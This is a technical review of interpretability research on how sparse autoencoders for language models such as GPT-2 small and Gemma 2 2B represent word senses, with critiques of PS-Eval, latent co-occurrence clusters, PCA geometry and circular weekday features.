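A more basic problem with the comparison is that most of these autoencoders are hardly sparse. JumpReLU with the lower threshold uses 831 latents to rebuild an activation of 768 entries. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing autoencoders, recommends training them at L0 values between 20 and 200. Only the two smaller TopK autoencoders fall within that range, and both are close to chance. A fair comparison of activation functions would hold L0 fixed at a value people use in practice.

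### Public autoencoders

The benchmark also works on autoencoders that other people have trained and released. Minegishi and colleagues tested three, for GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M (a small research model) and Gemma 2 2B. They report recall (r) and precision, from which we can calculate q = r(1 − precision)/precision. For GPT-2 small, a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.60 give 0.94 × 0.40/0.60, or about 63%. We can check this against the specificity they report, since q should equal one minus specificity.

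| Autoencoder for | Same latent when sense is the same | Same latent when sense differs, from precision | Same latent when sense differs, from specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 63% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 69% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 71% | 70% |

The two methods agree to within rounding. In GPT-2 small, the strongest latent stays the same in more than three-fifths of the pairs where the sense changes. A different strongest latent is good evidence of a different sense, since about 86% of the pairs with different strongest latents also have different senses. But only 22% of all pairs have different strongest latents.

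In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest latent is almost unrelated to the word's sense. It stays the same in 74% of same-sense pairs and in 70 or 71% of different-sense pairs. With 556 pairs of each kind, the difference between these rates has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the true difference could easily be zero. The same is true of Pythia.

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that each model needs its own tuning, and that larger models may have more complex activations. We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing three autoencoders that differ in so many ways. The Gemma autoencoder reads the twentieth layer, and the other two read the fourth. Judging by its file name, the Pythia autoencoder reads the output of attention. Minegishi and colleagues also chose the word pairs to suit GPT-2's tokens.

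### Layers and attention again

The findings about the sixth layer and the attention output are both based on specificity, which rises whenever the strongest latents change more often, whether or not the changes are related to sense.

This is part of what happened for attention. Its autoencoder had the highest specificity in the fourth layer but the lowest F1. Lowering q while holding r fixed would raise F1, so r must have fallen too. The strongest latent for attention output therefore also changes more often between sentences that use the word in the same sense. Attention may still separate senses better on balance, which we could check by comparing accuracy, the average of recall and specificity.

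We can make that comparison for two layers, the fourth and the sixth. In the width experiment, the sixth layer had lower accuracy than the fourth at four of the five widths. In the activation-function experiment, the ReLU results imply 0.73 for the sixth layer and 0.72 for the fourth. Neither result supports a marked improvement by the sixth layer, although senses could still become easier to separate in later layers. L0 also rises in deeper layers, so the strongest latent is drawn from a larger set of active latents. This could raise specificity even if the way GPT-2 represents senses doesn't change.

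### When the strongest latent isn't about sense

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning, and they suggest using the whole distribution of latents in future. In the earlier "bank" example, a word latent at 6 would be the strongest in every sentence. PS-Eval would record the same latent for the cheque sentence and the fishing trip sentence, even though the finance and river latents separated them perfectly.

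The result for Gemma is therefore compatible with an autoencoder that has many good latents for word senses that are never the strongest. The test could also fail in the other direction. If an autoencoder has separate latents for savings and loans, two financial uses of "bank" can have different strongest latents, which the test counts as an error.

Comparing whole lists of latents, as they propose, would avoid the first problem, but their cosine comparison lacks a necessary control. Distances were larger between latent lists than between activations, which they took as a sign that the model itself struggles to tell senses apart. But latent values are never negative and most are zero, so two lists that share few active latents have a cosine near 0 whatever the words mean. Activations don't have this structure, so a distance of 0.5 in one space isn't comparable to 0.5 in the other. The useful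 comparison is between different-sense and same-sense pairs within each space. If the latent lists of same-sense pairs are just as far apart as those of different-sense pairs, the large distances don't reflect differences in sense.

The labels are another source of error. An open space in a jungle is arguably not the same thing as a gap between teeth, but PS-Eval penalises an autoencoder for separating them. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *WiC is Not WSD* that Word-in-Context never specifies how small a difference in meaning should count as a different sense. (WSD stands for word sense disambiguation, where a system picks the right sense from a list.) They built a new set of pairs in the same style from WordNet and asked six open language models whether the senses matched. Average accuracy was 67.7%, rising to 71.9% when the prompt listed the possible senses.

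They then had annotators review 140 of the models' errors. In 76 cases, the annotators judged that the model was right and the label was wrong. This count probably overstates the number of wrong labels somewhat, because the annotators read the model's explanation before judging, and 100 of the cases had only one annotator. Still, a perfect score on pairs like these is probably neither possible nor desirable.

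However, noisy labels can't explain most of the errors on PS-Eval. In the cases that annotators attributed to how finely senses were distinguished, the language models had distinguished them too finely 31 times and too coarsely 14 times. The GPT-2 autoencoder far more often fails to distinguish senses. Its strongest latent is the same in 62% of different-sense pairs, but differs in only 6% of same-sense pairs. Word-in-Context also excludes WordNet's most closely related senses, so many of its different-sense pairs should be fairly easy to tell apart.

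### Separating classes of text

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) examines how each latent's values are distributed, not which latent is strongest. It compares Gemma 2 2B with its public autoencoders, and DeepSeek-R1 with another autoencoder, on five datasets. Two label words by part of speech or type of named entity, and three label longer texts by news topic, emotion or encyclopedia category. None labels word senses, so a latent could do well by separating the noun "space" from the verb without separating outer space from a gap.

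They first took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class and measured how many the classes shared. For the four parts of speech, the overlap was around 38% in Gemma itself and around 18% in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. Some of this drop is expected, since 80 is a much larger share of the units in a Gemma layer than of 16,000 latents.

Their main measure allows a unit to be active for several classes as long as its values differ between them. Suppose f_1 to f_k are the distributions of a unit's activation on each of k classes, M is their average, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The unit's separability is

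$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

This score is 0 when a unit behaves identically on all classes and 1 when its distributions for the classes don't overlap. Averaged over all units, the score for parts of speech was 0.343 in Gemma, 0.539 in the autoencoder with 16,000 latents and 0.600 in the one with 65,000. The order was the same on all five datasets, and the gains were smallest on emotions (0.322, 0.431 and 0.446).

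These scores have a weakness similar to that of specificity. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one class. A latent that fires on only one sentence in the dataset therefore scores 1, and a wider autoencoder presumably has more such latents. Scoring the same latents after shuffling the class labels would show how much of the gain comes from rarity alone.

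Their intervention experiments are better evidence. They tried to make the models lose one class while keeping the rest, and measured how much more accuracy fell on the target class than on the others. One method weakens a unit in proportion to how likely its current value is under the target class. This worked better on the autoencoder's latents than on the model's neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, but switching the relevant units off completely worked better on the latents in only 19 of 40. If each latent represented just one class, switching it off should do little harm to the others. The latents are evidently easier to separate than neurons, but many still respond to more than one class.

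### Eight features for each sense

Later evaluations mostly test other properties of autoencoders. For its main set of Gemma 2 autoencoders, *SAEBench* plots scores for prediction quality, automated descriptions of latents, absorption, the removal of spurious correlations, and how well a few latents predict a label, none of which test word senses.

He and colleagues did run one in 2026, but with an unusual kind of autoencoder. They trained it on the rows of the unembedding matrix, so its input is one fixed vector per token and it never sees a sentence. It writes the row for "bug" as a sparse sum of feature directions, some to do with insects and others with software, much as Arora and colleagues did with "tie". Context comes in when the model scores the word. If z_i is the coefficient of feature i in the word's row and h is the model's final activation, then the feature contributes

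$$c_i = z_i\,(h \cdot d_i)$$

to the word's logit. The coefficients z_i are the same in every sentence, but h is not, so insect features contribute more in a sentence about a crawling thing and software features in one about a crash.

For the test, they used CoarseWSD-20, a collection of 33,566 sentences labelled with the senses of 20 ambiguous words. It distinguishes only broad senses, such as the fruit and the company for "apple". For each sense, they used training sentences to select the eight features whose average contribution differed most between that sense and the others. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features contributed most in total. The percentages below are balanced accuracies, which give each sense equal weight.

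| | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B | R1-Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| Eight features, training labels shuffled | 40.8 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| All feature contributions | 94.7 | 97.0 | 89.2 |
| Full activation, nearest average | 95.8 | 97.1 | 92.0 |

(The R1-Llama column covers only the 13 words that are single tokens in its vocabulary.)

These scores are far higher than anything on PS-Eval, but the test is much easier. The senses are broader, and He and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the features, whereas PS-Eval uses whichever latent is strongest. They also use a feature's contribution however small it is, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary autoencoder's latents switch on and off with the sense.

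The last row tests Minegishi and colleagues' view that a model's own activations distinguish senses poorly. In all three models, assigning each sentence to the sense with the nearest average activation, as Coenen and colleagues did with BERT, was at least as accurate as using the features. The senses are already well separated in these models before an autoencoder is applied, although the models are newer than GPT-2 small and the activations come from the final layer instead of the fourth.

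## "How": latents that fire together, projected onto a plane

PS-Eval keeps only the strongest latent in each sentence, so it misses any sense that several latents represent together. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom describe a way to find such groups. They look for latents that tend to be active on the same tokens, then plot each group's activations with PCA. One group responds to "how", and different uses of the word occupy different corners of its plot. Other sentences fall between the corners, and Clarke et al. suggest that the model may be uncertain which use is meant in these.

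### From firing counts to a plot

Clarke and colleagues used publicly available SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Their method goes as follows:

1. Run text through the model and record which latents are active on each token. For GPT-2 small, a latent counts as active only if its value is above 1.5, a threshold meant to remove noise.
2. For every pair of latents, count the tokens on which both are active.
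3. Divide this count by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two is active. The result is the pair's Jaccard similarity.
4. Build a graph with latents as nodes and Jaccard similarities as the weights of the edges between them.
5. Remove the weak edges, choosing the cut-off so that the largest connected group has at most 200 latents. Many latents end up alone, and the remaining groups are the co-occurrence clusters.
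6. Find tokens that activate a cluster, list the values of the cluster's latents on each one, and run PCA on these lists.

Each point in the plot is thus the latent list for one occurrence of a word, and the decoder directions play no part.

The threshold of 1.5 matters for studying ambiguity. If a latent for one reading has an activation of 3 and a latent for another has an activation of 1.2, the second counts as inactive, so only fairly balanced mixtures of readings help link two latents.

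### What a Jaccard score measures

If n_i is the number of tokens on which latent i is active, and n_ij the number on which i and j are both active, the score is

$$J(i,j) = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}$$

Suppose one latent is active on 200 tokens, another on 300, and both on 100. At least one of them is active on 400 tokens, so their similarity is 100/400, or 0.25. If the two fired independently, we would expect them to share n_i n_j / N tokens, where n_i and n_j are the number of tokens each is active on and N is the size of the sample. One of Clarke and colleagues' samples had 2,048,000 tokens, which gives an expected count of 0.03. The observed count of 100 is more than 3,000 times the expected count.

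But two latents can have a high Jaccard score without firing together more often than chance. Two unrelated latents, each active on half of all tokens, score 0.33, which is higher than the closely associated pair above. The score also cannot exceed the smaller firing count divided by the larger. If one use of a word is 50 times rarer than another, their latents score at most 0.02, even if the rarer one never fires without the other. The cut-off may well remove such a link, so rare senses are likely to be missing from the clusters.

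In a separate comparison with chance, Clarke and colleagues found that many pairs of latents shared far fewer tokens than expected if they fired independently, and some shared more. The clusters come from the pairs with high overlap.

### Three uses of "how"

The "how" cluster has five latents, which fire mostly on "how". They come from an SAE with 24,576 latents on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small. Clarke and colleagues describe three uses of the word and list ten example sentences for each. The last column of the table describes what comes before "how" in those examples.

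| Use | Main latents | Examples | Text before "how" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 21547 | "just how difficult this issue is"; "you have no idea how happy you made me" | "just" in six; a form of "realize", "believe" or "no idea" in the other four |
| Manner | 11726 and 23664 | "guidelines on how doctors can ethically use"; "recommendations on how to secure the facility" | a preposition in all ten |
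| Question | 817 | "How did you guys meet?"; "How are ya?" | the end of a sentence or a speaker's name in all ten |

(They also give the degree latent's number as 21576. Either this is a misprint or the cluster has two degree latents, which would account for all five.)

The last column matters because GPT-2 passes information only from left to right, so the latents at "how" cannot reflect "difficult" or "doctors". For example, "They disagree about how much it costs" and "They disagree about how to pay" must have identical latent values at "how". The latents represent at most the use of "how" that the model predicts from the earlier words.

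This explains several examples that don't fit their labels. The manner list includes a sentence about drawing conclusions on "how much wetland methane", which is about an amount. But "how" follows a preposition in that sentence ("about"), as it does in the other nine. Clarke and colleagues describe the question use as asking about a state or condition. "How are ya?" does that, but "How bad is his rampage", "How important are early" and "How much Orange County housing" all ask about degree. The ten questions share a capitalised "How" at the start of a sentence. The cluster also has no corner for exclamations such as "How very interesting!", which begin the same way as questions.

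So the corners separate constructions, which only partly match differences in meaning. Giving the model the same questions in lower case would show how much the question latent depends on the capital letter.

Clarke and colleagues also sampled points between the question corner and the degree corner. Along the way, the activation shifted from one main latent to the other, while the remaining latents in the cluster were weakly active. One of these points came from a sentence containing "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. They suggest that several latents fire in such cases because more than one reading is possible. Sentences that are hard to classify seem to be more common in the middle, but Clarke and colleagues judged this by reading a sample.

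### Whose apostrophe?

In the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster that fires on possessives. The active token is usually the "s" after an apostrophe, or the apostrophe where no "s" follows, as in "sellers'". The plot has three corners, each with its own main latent. The researchers label these as things ("the result's significance"), particular people or groups ("Fisher's exact test") and people in general ("the sellers' promise").

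The label for things fits its examples well, but the other two labels fit less well. The corner for particular people includes "Buyer's Premium", "Owner's Manuals" and "Woman's Hour", while the corner for people in general includes "Jones' portion of the case" and a sentence about an actor called Majors. Spelling separates these two corners better, since the active token is an "s" in all eight examples for particular people and a bare apostrophe in all eight for people in general. Many examples in the first group are also parts of fixed names, and most owners in the second are parties to a legal case. "The seller's promise" and "the sellers' promise" differ in spelling but barely in the kind of owner, so comparing their latent values would show whether the latents follow spelling or the kind of owner.

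One main latent declines roughly linearly between corners while the other rises. Clarke and colleagues again attribute this to ambiguity. But an apostrophe comes after the owner's name, so the model has already received the word that identifies the owner as a person or a thing, which leaves less uncertainty than at "how".

Clarke and colleagues note a further problem with Gemma. In GPT-2 small, the latents in a cluster are usually among the most active on the plotted tokens, but in Gemma, stronger latents are more likely to lie outside the cluster. Two possessives can therefore share a corner even if different latents contribute most to their reconstructions. Reporting the cluster's share of the total activation would indicate how much the plot leaves out.

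### "Most of" and the difference between mixture and doubt

Another cluster in the same layer of Gemma fires on "of" after an expression of quantity. One latent, the hub, is active in every case. Clarke and colleagues describe it as a latent for "one of", but that description is too narrow, because the latent also fires on "some of" and "all of". Each of the other latents they describe responds to a particular quantity, and some quantities activate two of them.

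| Quantity | Latents active besides the hub |
|---|---|
| one of five | "one of n" |
| some of | "some of" |
| many of | "some of" stronger than "all of" |
| almost all of | "all of" stronger than "some of" |
| all of | "all of" |
| both of, each of | "one of n" and "all of" |

The plot resembles the one for "how", with points arranged between the corners, but the explanation differs. In "The ISO oversees most of the state's power grid", the two latents together represent one definite quantity rather than a choice between "some" and "all". Clarke and colleagues call this composition. In their account of an ambiguous "how", the two latents represent alternatives, only one of which is right.

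PCA cannot distinguish composition from ambiguity, because its only input is the latent values, and two half-active latents look the same in either case. Adding text before the word would help. If the latents represent alternatives, enough context should deactivate one of them, whereas both should stay active for "most of" however much context comes before it.

Some of the categories should be read with caution, because Clarke and colleagues used text-matching rules to sort the sentences by meaning and colour the plot. The rule for "both of" and "each of" also matches "neither of" and "either of", which mean something different. They found the boundary between "one of" and "one of n" the least clear and suggest that their labels may be part of the reason. Word order is probably another reason. In "one of five members", the number comes after "of", so a latent active at "of" can only predict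 it.

Clarke and colleagues were surprised to find composition at all, because training for sparsity works against it. An SAE can represent a red circle with a "red" latent and a "circle" latent, but a single "red circle" latent needs only one active latent instead of two. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines this in a model with two hidden dimensions, using data built from combinations of features. According to Clarke and colleagues' summary, SAEs in such toy models learned the combinations instead of the parts.

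The SAE's sparsity also seems to affect the "of" cluster. The SAE that produced it has an L0 of about 80. Another SAE for the same layer, with the same width but an L0 of 22, has a similar cluster in which the categories are much more distinct. Since both SAEs use the same language model, at least some of the mixing of categories must come from the autoencoder.

### Latents that never fire together

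If the SAE separated a word's senses perfectly, the latents for those senses would not cluster together directly. For example, if the latents for outer space and for gaps never fire on the same token, their Jaccard similarity is 0 and no edge connects them. They can join the same cluster only through other latents, such as a hub that fires on every "space". The method therefore favours words whose latents overlap. The points between the corners are partly a result of this selection, and don't show that mixtures are common among words in general.

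A cluster can omit a latent whose meaning is related to the others. One cluster in Gemma responds to the number words "two" to "ten" but not to "one", and ignores digits. Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the model's activations, to detect the words "one" to "ten". A latent that responds most strongly to "one" aligned more closely with the probe's direction than the cluster's latents did, but it rarely fired together with other number latents. They suspect feature absorption is the reason.

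In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) treat exclusion as evidence that latents belong together. When latents each cover part of a continuous range, such as temperature, two latents for distant parts should almost never fire together. Raw counts of shared tokens miss such pairs. They also don't distinguish latents for parts of one thing from latents for topics that often appear together.

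As an alternative, they fit an Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. Write s_i = 1 if latent i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active latents the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here h_i accounts for how often latent i fires overall, and J_ij (unrelated to the Jaccard score) measures the direct link between i and j after controlling for the other latents. The link is positive if the two latents tend to fire together, and negative if one tends not to fire when the other does. A group can have strong links of either sign.

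They compared this with four other measures on latents from Llama 3.1 8B, using three latents each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising links and the conditional probability of firing together grouped the nine latents most clearly. The cosine between decoder directions and the correlation between activation values did not recover the groups. The test was small and did not include Jaccard similarity, but the result for conditional probability suggests that counting shared tokens can work when the latents overlap enough.

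### Wider autoencoders

Clarke and colleagues compared seven SAEs for GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 49,152. As width increased, pairs of latents fired together steadily less often, and the clusters became smaller. The share of latents that belong to a cluster also fell, then levelled off. They conclude that co-occurrence is mainly a property of small SAEs.

The average pair of latents fires together less often in wider SAEs partly because there are more possible pairs. In these SAEs, the number of latents active on a token levels off at about 30, which makes 435 active pairs per token. At a width of 12,288 there are 75 million possible pairs, so in 2 million tokens the average pair fires together about 12 times. At 49,152 there are 1.2 billion possible pairs, and the average pair fires together less than once. This drop would happen even if every latent fired independently. Pairs that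 fire together more often than expected by chance also became less common, which is more informative.

The cluster sizes are harder to compare because the cut-off differs between SAEs. The rule caps the largest group at 200 latents, which is a quarter of the latents in the narrowest SAE but only 0.4% in the widest. Using the same Jaccard cut-off at every width would show whether the links weaken as the SAEs get wider.

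A narrow SAE may have to combine general latents where a wider one has room for a separate latent for each combination. For example, GPT-2 small has a cluster of five latents that fire at different positions in the random-looking part of a web address, which is typically about ten characters long. A wider SAE could have a separate latent for each position. If so, the mixing in the narrow SAE would tell us little about how the model itself counts characters.

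Clarke and colleagues think that clusters due to ambiguity might behave differently. As latents split, more possible meanings get their own latents, and an intentional pun may still need several of them at once. They also consider the possibility that a very wide SAE could have a separate latent for each ambiguous combination. Tracking the "how" cluster across SAE widths would be a good test, since the cluster should break up if composition causes the mixing and may grow if ambiguity does.

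### A triangle without senses

The corners of these plots are their most striking feature, but sparsity alone can produce them. Take three latents that never fire together, each with a value of 1 on a third of the tokens in the plot. The only possible lists are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). PCA works from the covariance matrix, which records how much each latent varies and how each pair varies together. Each latent has a variance of 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. Two latents are never active at once, so their covariance is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9:

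$$C = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along the principal components. The eigenvalue is 0 in the direction (1, 1, 1), because the three values always add up to 1. It is 1/3 in every direction perpendicular to that. The first two components therefore contain all the variance, so the plot has no distortion. Any two of the three points are √2 apart, so they form an equilateral triangle.

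The derivation doesn't depend on what the latents mean. The triangle would be the same if the three latents responded to commas, Korean text and the word "Tuesday". If one latent fires more often than the others, the eigenvalues change, but the three points stay √2 apart. Different activation strengths stretch the triangle, and strengths that vary from token to token turn each corner into an arm of points.

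The corners therefore give no evidence of senses beyond what the latents already provide. If three latents respond to three uses of "how", we know that from reading the sentences that activate them. The triangle adds only that the latents rarely fire together, which is easy to check directly from the counts.

With more latents, a two-dimensional plot leaves out some of the variance. Five latents that fire equally often and never together have a covariance matrix with four eigenvalues of 1/5 and one of 0, so two components hold only half the variance. Researchers must then choose which components to show. Clarke and colleagues plot the possessive and "of" clusters on the second and third components, and the number words on the first and third. This can be sensible, for example if the first component mostly reflects how active the hub is, but choosing components after seeing the plots makes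 it easier to find a neat shape.

They also chose the clusters by eye. In Gemma, they looked through the PCA plots of clusters with five to seven latents for ones they could interpret, and they say their list of examples is not exhaustive. They found Gemma's clusters generally less interpretable than GPT-2's. To judge how typical the "how" example is, we would need to know what share of all the clusters a second reader would describe the same way without seeing the plots.

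### Between the corners

Since exclusive latents produce corners automatically, the points between the corners may be more informative. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model is uncertain between two readings at these points. Both latents may instead apply, as in "both of", where there are few items and the statement covers all of them. Or the model may represent something for which the SAE has no latent, so the encoder approximates it with the nearest ones.

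These explanations imply different activation values for the two latents, at least in an idealised case. If the model weights two readings by probabilities that sum to 1, an even mixture gives each latent a value of 0.5. If both latents fully apply, each has a value of 1. If the activation has length 1 and points halfway between two decoder directions at right angles, each value is 0.71. The table shows where these points fall in the plane of the triangle above.

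| Cause of an even mixture | Values of the two latents | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that add up to 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.41 (on the edge) |
| One direction halfway between | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.58 (outside the edge) |
| Both fully present | 1 and 1 | 0.82 (as far out as a corner) |

In the possessive cluster, one latent falls roughly linearly as the other rises, which is consistent with weights that add up to a constant. But if two decoder directions have a cosine of c, a direction halfway between them gives each latent a value of 1/√(2 + 2c). At a cosine of 0.9 this is 0.51, which is too close to 0.5 to distinguish on a plot, so the plot is useful only if the cosine is fairly low. A model also need not represent uncertainty by scaling features in proportion to their probability, so we need other evidence to decide between the explanations.

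Any uncertainty about the sense of "how" should show up in GPT-2's predictions for the next word. After "how", an auxiliary verb such as "did" suggests a question, an adjective suggests degree, and "to" suggests manner. If a point lies halfway between the question and degree corners because GPT-2 is uncertain, GPT-2 should assign substantial probability to both auxiliaries and adjectives. These probabilities should also shift gradually along the line between the two corners.

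In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) ran a test of this kind on Gemma 2 9B. He grouped latents by their decoder directions, looked for groups whose activations formed a triangle or a tetrahedron, and selected 13. He calls a shape a tiling artifact if its latents cover different regions but their mixture carries no extra information. To rule this out, he described each occurrence by its barycentric coordinates, the weights that give its position as an average of the corners. He then tested whether these coordinates predicted the probabilities of 50 next tokens better than the best single latent in the group did.

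Five of the 13 groups passed the prediction test, either near the corners or in the interior. Three groups of randomly chosen latents had also passed the geometric screening, which shows how easily such shapes arise, but none passed the prediction test. One of the five groups, with corners for first, second and third person, passed only near the corners. In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, its coordinates predicted nothing, while the best single latent predicted a little.

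The test gives the coordinates an advantage, because a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers and a latent's value is only one. The coordinates can therefore predict more than a single latent even if each latent represents a separate fact and the model isn't weighing alternatives. Comparing the coordinates with the best pair of latents would be fairer. Levinson raises a similar concern about his strongest case, a group of 26 latents that may combine several distinctions.

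In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) controlled the ambiguity of sentences by changing the verb. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which would mean that the politician signed the bill, or with "was", which would make the bill the subject of a new clause. They replaced "signed" with "rejected", which allows only the first reading, or with "arrived", which allows only the second. Pythia 70M's probabilities for the comma and "was" shifted as expected.

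They then looked for the latents with the greatest effect on the difference between these probabilities in the ambiguous version. Most of the active latents favoured one reading, but some favoured the other at the same time. The researchers also strengthened or weakened selected latents to change which reading the model preferred. These results are better evidence for two simultaneous readings than a position on a plot, because they connect the latents to what the model predicts. The sets of selected latents are far from complete, though. A score of 1 would mean that the selected latents alone reproduce the model's preference, but the set for this sentence type scored 3.48 and the set for another type scored 0.20.

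The same design would work for "how". One could take a sentence from the middle of the plot and write two versions of the preceding text, one leading into a question and the other into a statement about degree. If the mixture reflects uncertainty, each version should move the point to a different corner. If both latents stay active in both versions, they probably represent properties that can both be present at once.

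One can test whether the encoder is interpolating by changing the autoencoder and keeping the model fixed. If a wider or sparser SAE has a single latent for the sentences in the middle, the earlier mixture was a substitute for that latent. The sharper categories in the "of" cluster at an L0 of 22 suggest that it was. One can also check whether the sentences in the middle form a distinct group in the model's original activations, as they might.

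Bhalla and colleagues show that latents can overlap even when nothing is ambiguous. They generated data from 48 known shapes, such as circles and spheres, and trained SAEs to reconstruct it. When they allowed many latents to be active at once, several redundant latents fired for each point, although every point had a definite position. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found the same kind of overlap among latents that represent years. Several latents cover each part of the range, and the activation of each rises and falls smoothly, even though a sentence that gives a year is unambiguous about which year it is.

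## Weekdays and months: a group of latents that spans one circular feature

Latents that overlap smoothly, as the ones for years do, may jointly represent one feature that needs more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to find such features with sparse autoencoders. Its clearest examples are the weekdays and the months, each arranged in a circle in calendar order. The weekdays are seven different words, so their circle doesn't show how a model represents the senses of one word. But a cluster of latents for a word like "how" might also represent one multidimensional feature rather than several separate uses, and the paper defines the difference.

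### Clustering by decoder direction

Clarke and colleagues grouped latents that fire on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues instead group latents whose decoder directions are similar:

1. Compute the cosine between decoder directions and put latents with similar directions in the same cluster.
2. Run the model's activations through the SAE, set every latent outside one cluster to zero, and decode what remains. Skip tokens that activate no latent in the cluster.
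3. Run PCA on these partial reconstructions and look for shapes that need at least two dimensions.

The points are therefore reconstructed vectors, unlike the latent lists in the "how" plot.

Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for most points on it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a single circle and found that the sparsity loss fell from 1.93 with two latents to about 1.27 with ten. With ten latents, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents were active for each point. Neighbouring directions then have high cosine similarity, so a chain of neighbours can link the whole circle.

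For GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly 500 of them. The most interesting clusters were for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters and found the weekdays and months again, but no other obvious case.

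The chain matters because most latents in a ring are not similar to one another. If seven directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, just above the cut-off, but days two apart have a cosine of −0.22. This may partly explain why decoder similarity failed in the test by Bhalla and colleagues, which used only three weekday latents. If those three were not neighbours, the latents that would have linked them were missing. Their objection still applies in general, because latents that cover distant parts of a feature need not have similar directions.

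The circles usually appear on the second and third principal components. The first component mostly reflects how strongly the cluster is active, so Engels and colleagues suggest the whole shape is more like a cone.

### Separable, mixed and irreducible features

Engels and colleagues define a feature f as a function that assigns a vector to each input on which the feature is active. To test whether a feature is really multi-dimensional, they rotate and shift its axes and split the coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature can be reducible in two ways.

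The feature is **separable** if some choice of axes makes a and b statistically independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

Their example is the latitude and longitude of places. The feature is a **mixture** if some choice of axes puts a share w of the inputs at b = 0 and leaves the rest elsewhere:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

Here δ(b) means b is exactly zero. Dog breeds would form a mixture if each breed had its own axis and only one axis were active at a time. A feature is **irreducible** if no combination of rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

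Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so they use two scores:

$$S(f) = \min_{R}\, I(a;b)$$

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ \Pr\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations R. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if they are independent. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, where ε = 0.1 sets the width of the band. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

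On the plane of GPT-2's weekday circle, S was 0.95 bits and M was 0.475. Engels and colleagues averaged the scores over several planes for each cluster and ranked the clusters by S(1 − M). Of the 1,000 clusters, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the scores another way moved the months to 105th. The scores therefore help narrow a search, but several clusters with no obvious interpretation rank above the weekdays.

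The weekday cluster's M of 0.475 is above the value of about 0.22 for points spread evenly around a circle. Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would also have a lower M, 2/7 or 0.29, because no narrow band reaches more than two corners. Their S would be about 1.95 bits, so the weekday cluster looks more reducible than a perfect heptagon on both scores. This is probably partly because weakly active tokens fall near the centre of the plot, where one band can contain them along with many of the stronger points for a single day.

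Under the strict definition, even a perfect heptagon is a mixture. If we choose the axes so that exactly one corner lies on the line b = 0, only a seventh of the points have b = 0. The same is true of seven spokes running out from a centre. The weekdays can be strictly irreducible only if some points also lie between the days.

### Applying the definitions to word senses

We can also apply these definitions to polysemy, although Engels and colleagues do not. If the values of the finance and river latents for "bank" vary from sentence to sentence but only one latent fires at a time, all financial uses lie on one axis and all river uses on the other, so the two latents form a mixture. M is at least as large as the share of the more common sense. If nine in ten uses are financial, M is at least 0.9 however the remaining uses are arranged, so comparing M across words requires a balanced sample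 of each word's senses.

Graded senses may not form a mixture. If a use can activate both latents in any proportion but their values always add up to the same total, all the points lie on one line, so a single dimension is enough. If the total also varies, the points fill a region of the plane, and the feature may be irreducible. Trott and Bergen's hybrid account, with distinct senses in a continuous space, would predict an intermediate pattern, with most uses near an axis and some spread between the axes.

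In a separable pair, by contrast, one latent might vary with the sense of "bank" and the other with whether the word is capitalized. If capitals are equally common in both senses, the two values could be independent, and a two-dimensional plot would show two unrelated features.

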